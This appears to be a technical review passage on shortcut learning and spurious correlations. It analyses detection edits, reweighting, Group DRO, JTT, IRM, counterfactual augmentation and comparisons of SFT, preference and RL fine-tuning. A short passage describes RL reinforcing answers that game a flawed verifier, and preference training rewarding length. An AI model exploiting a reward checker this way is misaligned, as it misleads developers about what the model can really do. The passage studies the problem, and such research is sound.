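For MultiNLI, step 1 produced 625 candidates and step 2 reduced them to 172. In one edited example, the premise was that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis was that neither may, because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote the hypothesis as a claim that the temples cannot use the form because the style is unknown, and deleted "all" from the premise. The edit removed four of the patterns, and the two sentences still contradict each other.

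Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, whose shortcuts on this dataset were already known. The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and these results were the same across three training runs. The table shows five of the ten patterns, and the changes in probability appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (points) | Confirmed for |
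|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

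The last pattern has the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. This evidence is weak because the pattern's effect is about as large as some of the confirmed ones, and the test had only 27 pairs of texts and, by their own estimate, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. RoBERTa's results are better evidence, since removing three patterns that BERT used had little effect on RoBERTa.

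On CivilComments, the edits confirmed all ten patterns for both models, but when a comment contained several patterns, the edit usually removed them together. A stricter test that removed one pattern at a time confirmed nine of the ten for BERT. On two sets of film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the patterns that had enough examples to test (eight for IMDB and five for SST-2). Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because the patterns were words such as "excellent", which express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect.

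That reasoning makes it unclear whether the models used a shortcut on CivilComments, where removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, a drop of about 67 points. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, but the edited comments were supposed to remain toxic without them, so the large drop suggests that the models depend too heavily on explicit insults. The edits establish only that a model uses a pattern, and whether that pattern is a shortcut depends on what the developer intended.

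A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits. The edit had removed the pattern in 98 cases and left the correct label unchanged in 94 (45 of 50 for natural language inference and 49 of 50 for CivilComments). The five failures in natural language inference were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely". Still, if 10% of edits changed the correct label, a perfect model's probability for the old label could fall by up to 10 percentage points on average, which is as large as several of the confirmed effects.

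The MultiNLI edits also started from examples where the pattern's usual label was right. Clumsy rewriting could lower a model's confidence in that label, even if the pattern had no influence on its prediction. Comparing these edits with paraphrases that keep the pattern would separate the two effects, much as Mixed-Same backgrounds did for images. RoBERTa's small response to some of the same edits suggests that rewriting does not always cause a large drop.

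UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a short true-or-false expression can describe, which excludes shortcuts such as topic or style. GPT-4o's training data probably also included descriptions of the well-known cues in MultiNLI, so rediscovering them is weaker evidence that it can find new ones. For images, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automatically searches for spurious concepts in a vision transformer, using a map of how the model's internal concepts depend on each other. The paper's examples come from two ImageNet classes, freight cars and hummingbirds.

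### Errors that a pattern accompanies and errors that it causes

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 30% of comments that mention a religion and on 10% of the others. Error-based grouping would correctly pick out the comments that mention a religion. But, as with the CivilComments errors described earlier, those comments may be harder to judge for reasons other than the mention itself, such as length or sarcasm.

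A paired edit can test the explanation. If removing the mention from each comment in the first set, without changing the comment's correct label, lowers the error rate from 30% to 25%, the mention accounts for about 5 of the 20 points. The edits must include examples that the model got wrong. UNMASK's test on MultiNLI instead removes a pattern from examples where the pattern points to the correct label. This shows that the pattern influences the model, but not how many errors it causes.

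The difference affects the choice of remedy. If the mention causes only 5 of the 20 points, balancing the training data so that religion no longer predicts toxicity would probably leave most of the gap. The developer would do better to find out what else distinguishes those comments.

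## Rebalancing the data and changing the training objective

After identifying a shortcut, a developer can retrain the model on data in which the shortcut feature no longer predicts the label, or retrain it with a different objective. The choice depends mainly on what the developer knows about the training examples.

### Subsampling and reweighting

If every training example has a group label, the developer can discard examples until all groups are the same size. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images, so this subsampling keeps only 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images. Reweighting keeps every image but multiplies each image's loss by a weight, which is larger for images from rare groups. Developers usually choose weights that add up to the same total in each group.

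Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use weights that break the link between label and shortcut and change nothing else. For an example with label $y$ and shortcut value $v$, the weight is

$$u(y,v) = \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}$$

The numerator is how often the combination would occur if label and shortcut were independent, and the denominator is how often it actually occurs. The table shows both kinds of weight for Waterbirds.

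| Group | Training images | Weight for equal group totals | Weight $u(y,v)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.1 | 0.27 |

With either set of weights, the background gives no information about the bird. The first set raises the waterbirds' share of the data from 23% to 50%, while the second leaves it unchanged.

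Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor for data weighted by $u(y,v)$ depends only on the core feature, and that its expected loss stays the same however the link between label and shortcut changes. The proof assumes that the core feature can be fully recovered from the input. It also assumes that every combination of label and shortcut occurs in training, because reweighting has no effect on a group with no examples.

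Large weights make training noisier, because a few images have a lot of influence. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i u_i)^2 / \sum_i u_i^2$, is a standard measure of this effect. It is about 1,190 images for the weights $u(y,v)$ and about 650 for equal group totals. To reduce the noise, Makar and colleagues add a penalty that makes the network's features similarly distributed on both backgrounds. The penalty works properly only with the weights, because most birds on water in the unweighted data are waterbirds, so even a network that ignored the background would have different feature distributions on water and on land.

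Reweighting has a more serious problem in models that can fit every training example. In a linear classifier, the weights affect how quickly gradient descent fits each example, but not the maximum-margin classifier it approaches. In the earlier case of five minority examples among 100, giving those five 19 times the weight would eventually lead to the same classifier as equal weights, which memorises the five.

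Subsampling does change the limit. With five examples from each group, using the shortcut helps one group exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the shortcut weight is zero. The core weight is about 0.45, and a new example from either group gets a score of 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09. The example is classified correctly, but only by a small margin, because memorisation still accounts for most of the score on each training example.

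Idrissi and colleagues (2021) found that simple balancing of this kind can compete with more elaborate methods on worst-group accuracy. A developer who has only class labels can balance the classes instead, but the result is less predictable. LaBonte and colleagues (2024) found that in fine-tuned models, drawing the rarer class more often or giving it more weight can lower worst-group accuracy as training continues. Discarding examples from the larger class worked better on some datasets, depending on how the groups were distributed. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so discarding landbirds at random until the classes are equal would leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

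### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. If $\hat L_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss on group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \hat L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g \hat L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two forms are equal because the worst possible mixture of groups puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. The finished model does not need group labels to make predictions.

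The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues alternates between changing the weights $q$ and changing the model. It first raises the weight of groups with a high loss,

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta \hat L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta \hat L_h}}$$

and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The table shows one such change for four groups that start with equal weights of 0.25 and a step size $\eta$ of 0.5.

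| Group | Loss | Factor $e^{0.5 \times \text{loss}}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.82 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.18 |

If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, group 3 would have a weight of 0.82 and group 2 would have nearly all the rest. In practice, the model improves on the groups with more weight, their losses fall, and the weights change again. An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group was worst at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that, for convex losses, their own algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer with their algorithm than with ordinary training.

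This objective can fail when a large network fits the training data completely. If the loss is close to zero on every example, it is close to zero in every group, so the solution is nearly optimal for both ERM and Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues compared such networks with ones that they kept from fitting all the training data, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

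| Dataset and training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, complete fit | 60.0% (97.3%) | 76.9% (97.4%) |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% (95.7%) | 84.6% (96.6%) |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% (93.8%) | 86.0% (93.2%) |
| CelebA, complete fit | 41.1% (94.8%) | 41.1% (94.7%) |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% (95.8%) | 86.7% (93.5%) |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% (94.6%) | 88.3% (91.8%) |
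| MultiNLI, complete fit | 65.7% (82.5%) | 66.4% (82.0%) |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

When the networks fit the training data completely, Group DRO was no better than ERM on CelebA and only slightly better on MultiNLI. The paper reports no improvement in this setting, but its Waterbirds figure is 17 points higher for Group DRO than for ERM. The networks classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly, so they fit these examples but failed to generalise from them.

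Regularisation alone made ERM worse on both image datasets. A regularised network cannot fit every example, and under ERM the errors fall on the minority because it contributes little to the average loss. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on the training data was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for Group DRO. The penalty had to be very strong, with a coefficient of 1.0 instead of the usual 0.0001. For the BERT model on MultiNLI, only early stopping helped, and a stronger penalty did not.

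Even with the strong penalty, models generalise less well on small groups. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest group and by 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a hyperparameter. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the drop from training to test varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

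Group DRO is also more complicated than using fixed weights, so it should perform better to be worth using. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with sampling every group equally often, choosing each method's settings by its validation accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

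Equal sampling achieved most of the improvement on the image datasets but worsened results on MultiNLI, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the Group DRO solution, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Such weights may not exist for neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. In a counterexample with two data points, the larger of the two losses can be kept to 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a solution that favours one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

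### Using a first model's errors

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no group labels for the training data. The developer trains a first model briefly with ERM and collects the set $E$ of training examples it gets wrong. A second model then trains on all the examples, with those in $E$ counting $\lambda$ times as much:

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

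Like the error-based groups of Garg and colleagues, this method works only if the first model mostly follows the shortcut. Suppose minority examples make up 5% of the data and $\lambda = 20$. If the first model follows the shortcut 98% of the time, the minority's share of the total weight rises to 43%. At 90%, it rises to only 25%. The first model's training must also stop before the model fits the exceptions. Liu and colleagues used validation data with group labels to choose both the stopping point and $\lambda$.

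JTT upweights all errors, including mislabelled examples and examples that are hard for unrelated reasons. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a related way to find minority examples, which is to score training examples by difficulty. They fine-tuned pretrained models on subsets chosen by these scores, using ten datasets with known shortcuts. Two of the scores, based on how wrong or how uncertain a trained model was about each example, were substantially better than chance at finding minority examples on the five datasets compared.

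A third score counts how often a model learns an example and then forgets it. Its average precision on Waterbirds was 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for random ordering. The improvement over random ordering was smaller on MetaShift, at 35.9% compared with 30.4%. Scores based on distances between pretrained features performed about as well as random ordering on three of the more realistic datasets.

Selecting difficult examples sometimes produced a subset with a higher proportion of minority examples and a weaker correlation between the shortcut and the label, but training on such subsets did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that models trained on different 10% subsets could have similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy. A likely reason is that a subset of difficult examples differs from the original data in more than its group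 proportions.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Sometimes the developer has no group labels but knows that the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals. If the shortcut is more reliable in some environments than in others, this difference can help to identify it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for features on which the same head is the best one in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty to the loss $R_e$ of each environment $e$:

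$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{ds} R_e(s f)\Big|_{s=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $s$ multiplies the model's scores. The derivative is zero if making the model slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment.

The two parts of Colored MNIST's training data can serve as environments. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in the first and 80% in the second, while shape agrees with it in 75% of images in both. A model that uses only colour does best overall by giving its answers a probability of 85%, which is too low in the first environment and too high in the second. The two derivatives are about −0.087 and 0.087, so the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is about 0.015. A model that uses only shape can give its answers a probability of 75%, which is correct in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

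The two losses sum to about 0.85 for the colour model and 1.12 for the shape model. Of these two models, the shape model has the lower IRM objective if $\lambda$ is above about 19.

The penalty fails when the shortcut is equally correlated with the label in every environment. If colour agreed with the label in 90% of images in both environments, a model using colour would also have no penalty, and training would favour it because its loss is lower. Randomly splitting one dataset into "environments" would therefore not help.

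Two shortcuts can also cancel each other. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in the first environment and 80% in the second, while the background agrees in 80% and then 90%, independently of colour. A model that adds the two cues with equal weight has the same distribution of scores in both environments, so it can have a penalty of zero. Its accuracy is 85%, and IRM would select it over a model that uses shape. Adding environments with other combinations of the two correlations could rule this model out.

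IRM can also fail in the opposite way, by penalising the core feature because its relation to the label varies between environments. In the earlier X-ray example, the same shadow meant a much higher probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai than at NIH. A model that used only the shadow would be miscalibrated in at least one hospital, and IRM would penalise it, even though a doctor would want the model to use the shadow.

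IRM has the same weakness as Group DRO in large networks. If a network fits every training example with high confidence, the derivative is close to zero in every environment, whichever features the network uses.

### Adding edited examples

Counterfactual augmentation adds training examples that break the correlation between the shortcut and the label. Kaushik and colleagues asked people to edit texts, including film reviews, so that the correct label changed but as little else as possible did. The model is then trained on both the original and edited versions. Suppose most reviews of horror films in a dataset are negative. When an editor rewrites a negative one as positive, the word "horror" stays in the text, so it appears once with each label and doesn't help predict the label across these pairs.

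The same mechanism can remove core features. Suppose a review says "a wonderful film" and ends with "9/10", and the editor changes only "wonderful" to "terrible". The rating now appears once with each label, so a model trained on many such pairs would learn to ignore ratings, although they are good evidence of sentiment. Joshi and He found that narrow edits can keep a model from learning valid features that the editors left alone, and can strengthen spurious correlations already in the data. For instance, if most editors reverse a review by inserting "not", then "not" becomes a cue. The HANS examples that McCoy and colleagues added to BERT's training data seem to have made the passive a cue in the same way.

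For images, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) automates the editing. It starts from a classifier that already relies on a shortcut:

1. A generative model changes each image as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, who can be a human expert or another model, decides whether the edited image really belongs to the new class.
3. If it does not, the classifier reacted to something other than the core feature. The edited image goes into the training data with its original label.
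4. The classifier trains further on the enlarged dataset.

Unlike the edited reviews, these images keep their label but lose the shortcut that went with it, so they often fall into the minority groups. The method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, and it can work even if a minority group was empty. But it needs a generator that makes realistic edits and a teacher who does not rely on the same shortcut.

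### Comparisons on shared datasets

Results from different papers are hard to compare because training settings strongly affect worst-group accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst-group accuracy of seven methods on image data in one table.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Coloured digits |
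|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 30.9% |
| Resampling | 77.7% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 72.2% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.3% | 84.1% | 73.2% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 72.9% |
| ElRep | 88.8% | 91.4% | 72.1% | 46.5% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% | 73.6% |

LISA trains on blends of examples from different groups, PDE expands the training set gradually, and ElRep penalises large features in the last layer. Park and colleagues propose SCER, which averages each group's features and treats the difference between groups with the same label as the direction of the shortcut. It then adds terms to the worst-group loss that penalise the head for relying on that direction and reward it for relying on the difference between classes.

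Resampling was within two points of Group DRO on all four datasets, which fits Idrissi and colleagues' result. The newer methods did much better on Waterbirds, but PDE and ElRep did worse than ERM on MetaShift, so a good result on Waterbirds, the best-known dataset, may not carry over to others. SCER had the highest score on every dataset, tying on CelebA, but several of its leads were under one point.

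Many of the Waterbirds and CelebA figures in the table come from earlier papers, so it does not fully solve the problem of different settings. It lists Group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, while Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4%. This difference is larger than any newer method's advantage over Group DRO in the table. Some independent comparisons have found that ERM can match or beat the specialised methods, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026).

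The reproducibility study tested five remedies under much harder conditions than usual. Except for one naturally small medical dataset, each dataset had 800 training images and 200 validation images. The smallest groups had eight images for training and two for validation. In the "symmetric" version of a dataset, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of each class's images. In the "asymmetric" version, one class had the shortcut feature in half of its images and the other in 2%. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three of the remedies. In these results, DFR (which retrains only the last layer) and Group DRO had access to the true group labels.

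| Task | Shortcut | Before | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, symmetric | Background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| The same, asymmetric | | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| The same, asymmetric | | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | Gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
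| The same, asymmetric | | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Cancer in tissue, symmetric | Hospital's colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| The same, asymmetric | | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the nine datasets, was 22% before correction, 36% with DFR, 48% with Group DRO and 63% with CFKD. The other two remedies, which use the shortcut's direction in feature space, averaged 48% and 61%. On the study's main measure, the average of the four group accuracies, CFKD was best on six of the nine datasets. The study concludes that methods based on explanations of the model's decisions generally work better than DFR and Group DRO.

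This conclusion probably does not extend to most fine-tuning. All the networks started from random weights, so they had no pretrained features for a new head to use. To give every method the same data, the researchers also had to train DFR's new head on images the network had already seen. On most datasets, that meant 32 images that the network already classified perfectly, which left almost nothing to learn. DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods on the follicle images, where the network was only 81.6% accurate on the new head's training data and the smallest group had 93 images.

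Group DRO faced a similar handicap, because it started from a network that had often fitted the training data already. CFKD, on the other hand, had extra help. Its teacher was a model trained on a balanced version of each dataset, as a substitute for a human expert. CFKD makes four edited versions of each image, so a person would have to judge up to 4,000 images per dataset, while labelling the shortcut directly would take 1,000 judgements. Both authors of the study have also published work on CFKD. (They do report its failure on the asymmetric cancer images, which they could not explain.)

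### Group labels in the validation set

Most of these methods have settings to choose, and the choice can matter as much as the method. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with Group DRO, the run with the highest average accuracy on each of the three datasets was the one that fit the training data completely. A developer who could measure only average accuracy would choose that run and get worst-group accuracies of 76.9%, 41.1% and 66.4%, instead of the 86.0%, 88.3% and 77.7% from stopping early. On CelebA, this choice would lose the entire benefit of Group DRO.

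A method that trains without group labels can still need them for choosing its settings, as JTT does. This requires far fewer labels, since a validation set is usually smaller than the training set, but the validation set must contain enough minority examples. When a group has only two validation images, as in most of the reproducibility study's datasets, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on half of such images has a 25% chance of scoring 100%, and a model that is right on 80% of them has a 36% chance of scoring less. A developer who compares dozens of settings is therefore likely to find a poor one that scores 100%.

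The study found signs that validation data can fail to identify the best settings. For one of the methods that use the shortcut's direction, applying the correction in layer 6 gave the best network on the asymmetric hair-colour images, but layer 1 did best on the validation set. Group DRO's results were steadier than those of some more flexible methods, possibly because it had fewer settings to choose.

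The researchers inferred group labels by clustering heatmaps of the evidence behind each prediction, but this produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. On the asymmetric cancer images, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with true labels but 38.6% with inferred ones, which was lower than before the correction.

Of the symmetric smiling images that the clustering assigned to one minority group, only 20% belonged there. These wrong labels did more harm here in choosing between networks than in training them. One of the direction-based methods produced a network about as good as the best one trained with true labels, but it ranked twelfth on the wrongly labelled validation images.

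### A second shortcut without labels

Balancing the data on one shortcut leaves any other shortcut in place. For example, in a version of UrbanCars, the background and the object beside the car might each match the car's class 95% of the time, independently of each other. A developer who knows about the background could label it and balance the four combinations of class and background. The background would then no longer predict the class, but the object would still match the class in 95% of the examples in each of the four groups.

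A model that relies only on the object would have a worst-group accuracy of 95% on these groups, and the developer would probably consider the problem solved. Its accuracy would be zero on cars beside an unusual object. Group DRO would not help, because it uses the same four groups. Training might even make the model rely more on the object, since the background is no longer a competing cue.

Unplanned shortcuts like this appeared in the reproducibility study. A few tissue images had a black bar across them, and in the symmetric dataset the bar occurred only with healthy tissue. When the researchers tried to infer the groups, the clustering separated the images by the bar instead of the hospital's colour cast. On the hair-colour images, it often grouped them by background colour instead of gender. The researchers had no labels for these features, so they could not measure whether the remedies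 made the models rely on them more or less.

CFKD could in principle correct several shortcuts at once, because it edits whatever the classifier responds to and the teacher only has to recognise the class. The study did not test this, since it measured performance for only one shortcut in each dataset.

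## Supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

The models in the last section assign one of a fixed set of labels. A language model instead generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The methods for fine-tuning it reward different things, so a shortcut that improves the training score under one method may not do so under another.

### What each method rewards

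In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts $x$ with good answers $y$ and trains the model to reproduce the answers. The loss is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

$$-\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to a token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Every token counts toward the loss, whether or not it affects the answer's correctness. SFT also does not train the model to use any part of the prompt that is the same in every training example, because a model that ignores that part can reproduce the answers equally well.

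Preference methods also use bad answers. DPO (direct preference optimisation) takes a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same prompt, and compares their probabilities with those under the original model $\pi_0$:

$$m = \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, as in the two-feature example. Anything the two answers share roughly cancels out, so DPO rewards whatever distinguishes them. Suppose the chosen answer contains an irrelevant date and the rejected one does not. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the date's probability from 0.1% to nearly 100% raises $m$ from 0 to 0.69 and cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.41, without making the model more accurate. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs, but if the answer with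 the date were marked good, raising the date's probability would lower the loss there too. Length is a common cue in real preference data, and earlier studies found cases in which preference training mainly taught models to write longer answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones with a high reward more probable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the main difference from SFT, which learns from answers that experts wrote. For mathematics or code, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program that checks the answer. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

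$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, the two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the six each have −0.58. Training then makes the two more probable and the six less probable.

RL reinforces a shortcut if the verifier rewards it and the model sometimes uses it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a simple task in which the model must replace digits with pairs of digits according to a table, but the verifier checks only the last pair. The verifier never rejects a correct answer, but it gives the same reward to an answer with only the last pair right as to a fully correct one.

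### SFT, DPO and KTO with spurious features

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared SFT, DPO and KTO on nine datasets with planted spurious patterns. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned Llama models (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) with the pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples, then tested the resulting 162 models on broader data. Each cell in the table gives accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over the three models.

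| Task | Pattern in the correct or chosen answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Contain a particular word | 55.1 → 56.7% | 77.5 → 78.1% | 80.2 → 80.7% |
| Mathematics | Lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3% | 78.7 → 77.9% | 80.0 → 75.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Contain a particular word | 46.6 → 46.9% | 30.5 → 30.7% | 31.1 → 30.6% |
| Questions about a passage | Contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3% | 31.1 → 30.2% | 30.4 → 31.7% |
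| Questions about a passage | Come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0% | 30.5 → 30.1% | 30.2 → 29.0% |
| Questions about a passage | Are always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8% | 30.9 → 28.4% | 30.7 → 20.0% |
| Following instructions | Use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9% | 40.1 → 37.1% | 38.4 → 39.9% |
| Following instructions | Obey a length limit and end each sentence with a set word | 0 → 0% | 3.9 → 4.2% | 0.1 → 0.2% |
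| Following instructions | Avoid one word and end each sentence with another | 0 → 0% | 11.9 → 13.3% | 0.2 → 0.6% |

The largest drop came from SFT when the chosen answer was "no answer", where even the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47.2% to 7.0%. KTO on the same data cut the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 29.7% to 6.9%, but the largest model's only from 34.1% to 31.2%.

All three methods almost always fail when the model must limit the length of its sentences and end each one with a set word. They do little better when it must avoid one word and end each sentence with another. DPO's average of 11.9% on this second task comes almost entirely from the smallest model, which scored 34.0%. The scores are about as low when 10% of the examples are spurious as when 90% are, so the amount of contamination does not explain them. The tasks may be too hard for these models, or the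 checks too strict.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are relatively robust in mathematics and that SFT does better on questions about a passage. But the training settings also differed. SFT made three passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass with a rate of 0.000003. DPO's accuracy stays between 77.5% and 78.7% in all the mathematics runs and between 28.4% and 31.1% in all the passage runs. Accuracy would be just as stable if training had hardly changed the model. The comparison doesn't include scores for the original models, which would show whether that happened.

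The results are also weak evidence about shortcuts. In mathematics, SFT's accuracy rose when more of the data carried the pattern, whereas reliance on the pattern should have lowered it. The "no answer" result probably reflects a learned habit, but when 90% of the answers are identical, a model can learn to repeat that answer without relying on any cue. A more direct test would compare how often each model inserts a needless date with how often the original model does.

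### The dispute over SFT and RL

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim that RL leads to better OOD performance than SFT. They used two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. One is a card game in which the model must combine four card values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. The other is street navigation from written directions. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B briefly with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of compute for each.

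To change the rule in the card game, they trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10 and tested with them worth 11, 12 and 13. To change it in navigation, they trained with compass directions ("north") and tested with relative ones ("left"). To change the appearance, they trained on black suits and tested on red ones, or trained in New York and tested in nine cities around the world. The table gives OOD scores. For navigation under a new rule, the score is the share of single steps that were correct. The other scores are success rates.

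| Task | Change at test time | Starting checkpoint | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face-card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | Face-card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | Names of directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | Names of directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, images | Black to red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
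| Navigation, images | New York to other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Every score fell with more SFT and rose with RL, but some of these differences are less reliable than others. The test with other cities has only 18 routes, and its three percentages match 3 successes at the start, 2 after more SFT and 14 after RL, so the drop under SFT is one route.

The red-suit result seems to reflect damage to the model's ability to read the cards, which is closer to feature distortion than to a shortcut. It does not show reliance on a shortcut, because every card in training was black and colour could not help to predict the answer. Chu and colleagues found that recognition got worse with more SFT and better with more RL. SFT also did poorly on the image version with black cards, staying below about 30% at every learning rate they tried. RL gave the model a more direct incentive to read the cards,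 because the reward included a penalty of 1.5 for misreading them.

The rule changes are better candidates for shortcut learning. The training prompt always stated the same rule, so a model could ignore it and treat every king as 10. This is a shortcut under the behavioural definition because a model that used the stated rule could still apply a new one. But the new card values also require arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training, and every test hand contained a face card. Low accuracy could therefore come from either the changed rule or the unfamiliar numbers. In navigation, the fall from 80.8% to 1.3% seems more likely to come from a model continuing to answer "north", but Chu and colleagues did not count such answers.

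RL also had limits in these experiments. Without initial SFT, it failed completely on the text version of the card game because the model's answers were too unstructured to earn a reward. When RL started from a checkpoint that SFT had badly overfitted, OOD accuracy did not recover. Both results make sense if RL can only reinforce successes that the model already produces. RL training also allowed several attempts per problem, with feedback after each one, as the test did. With a single attempt, RL's OOD gain on the text card game was only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten.

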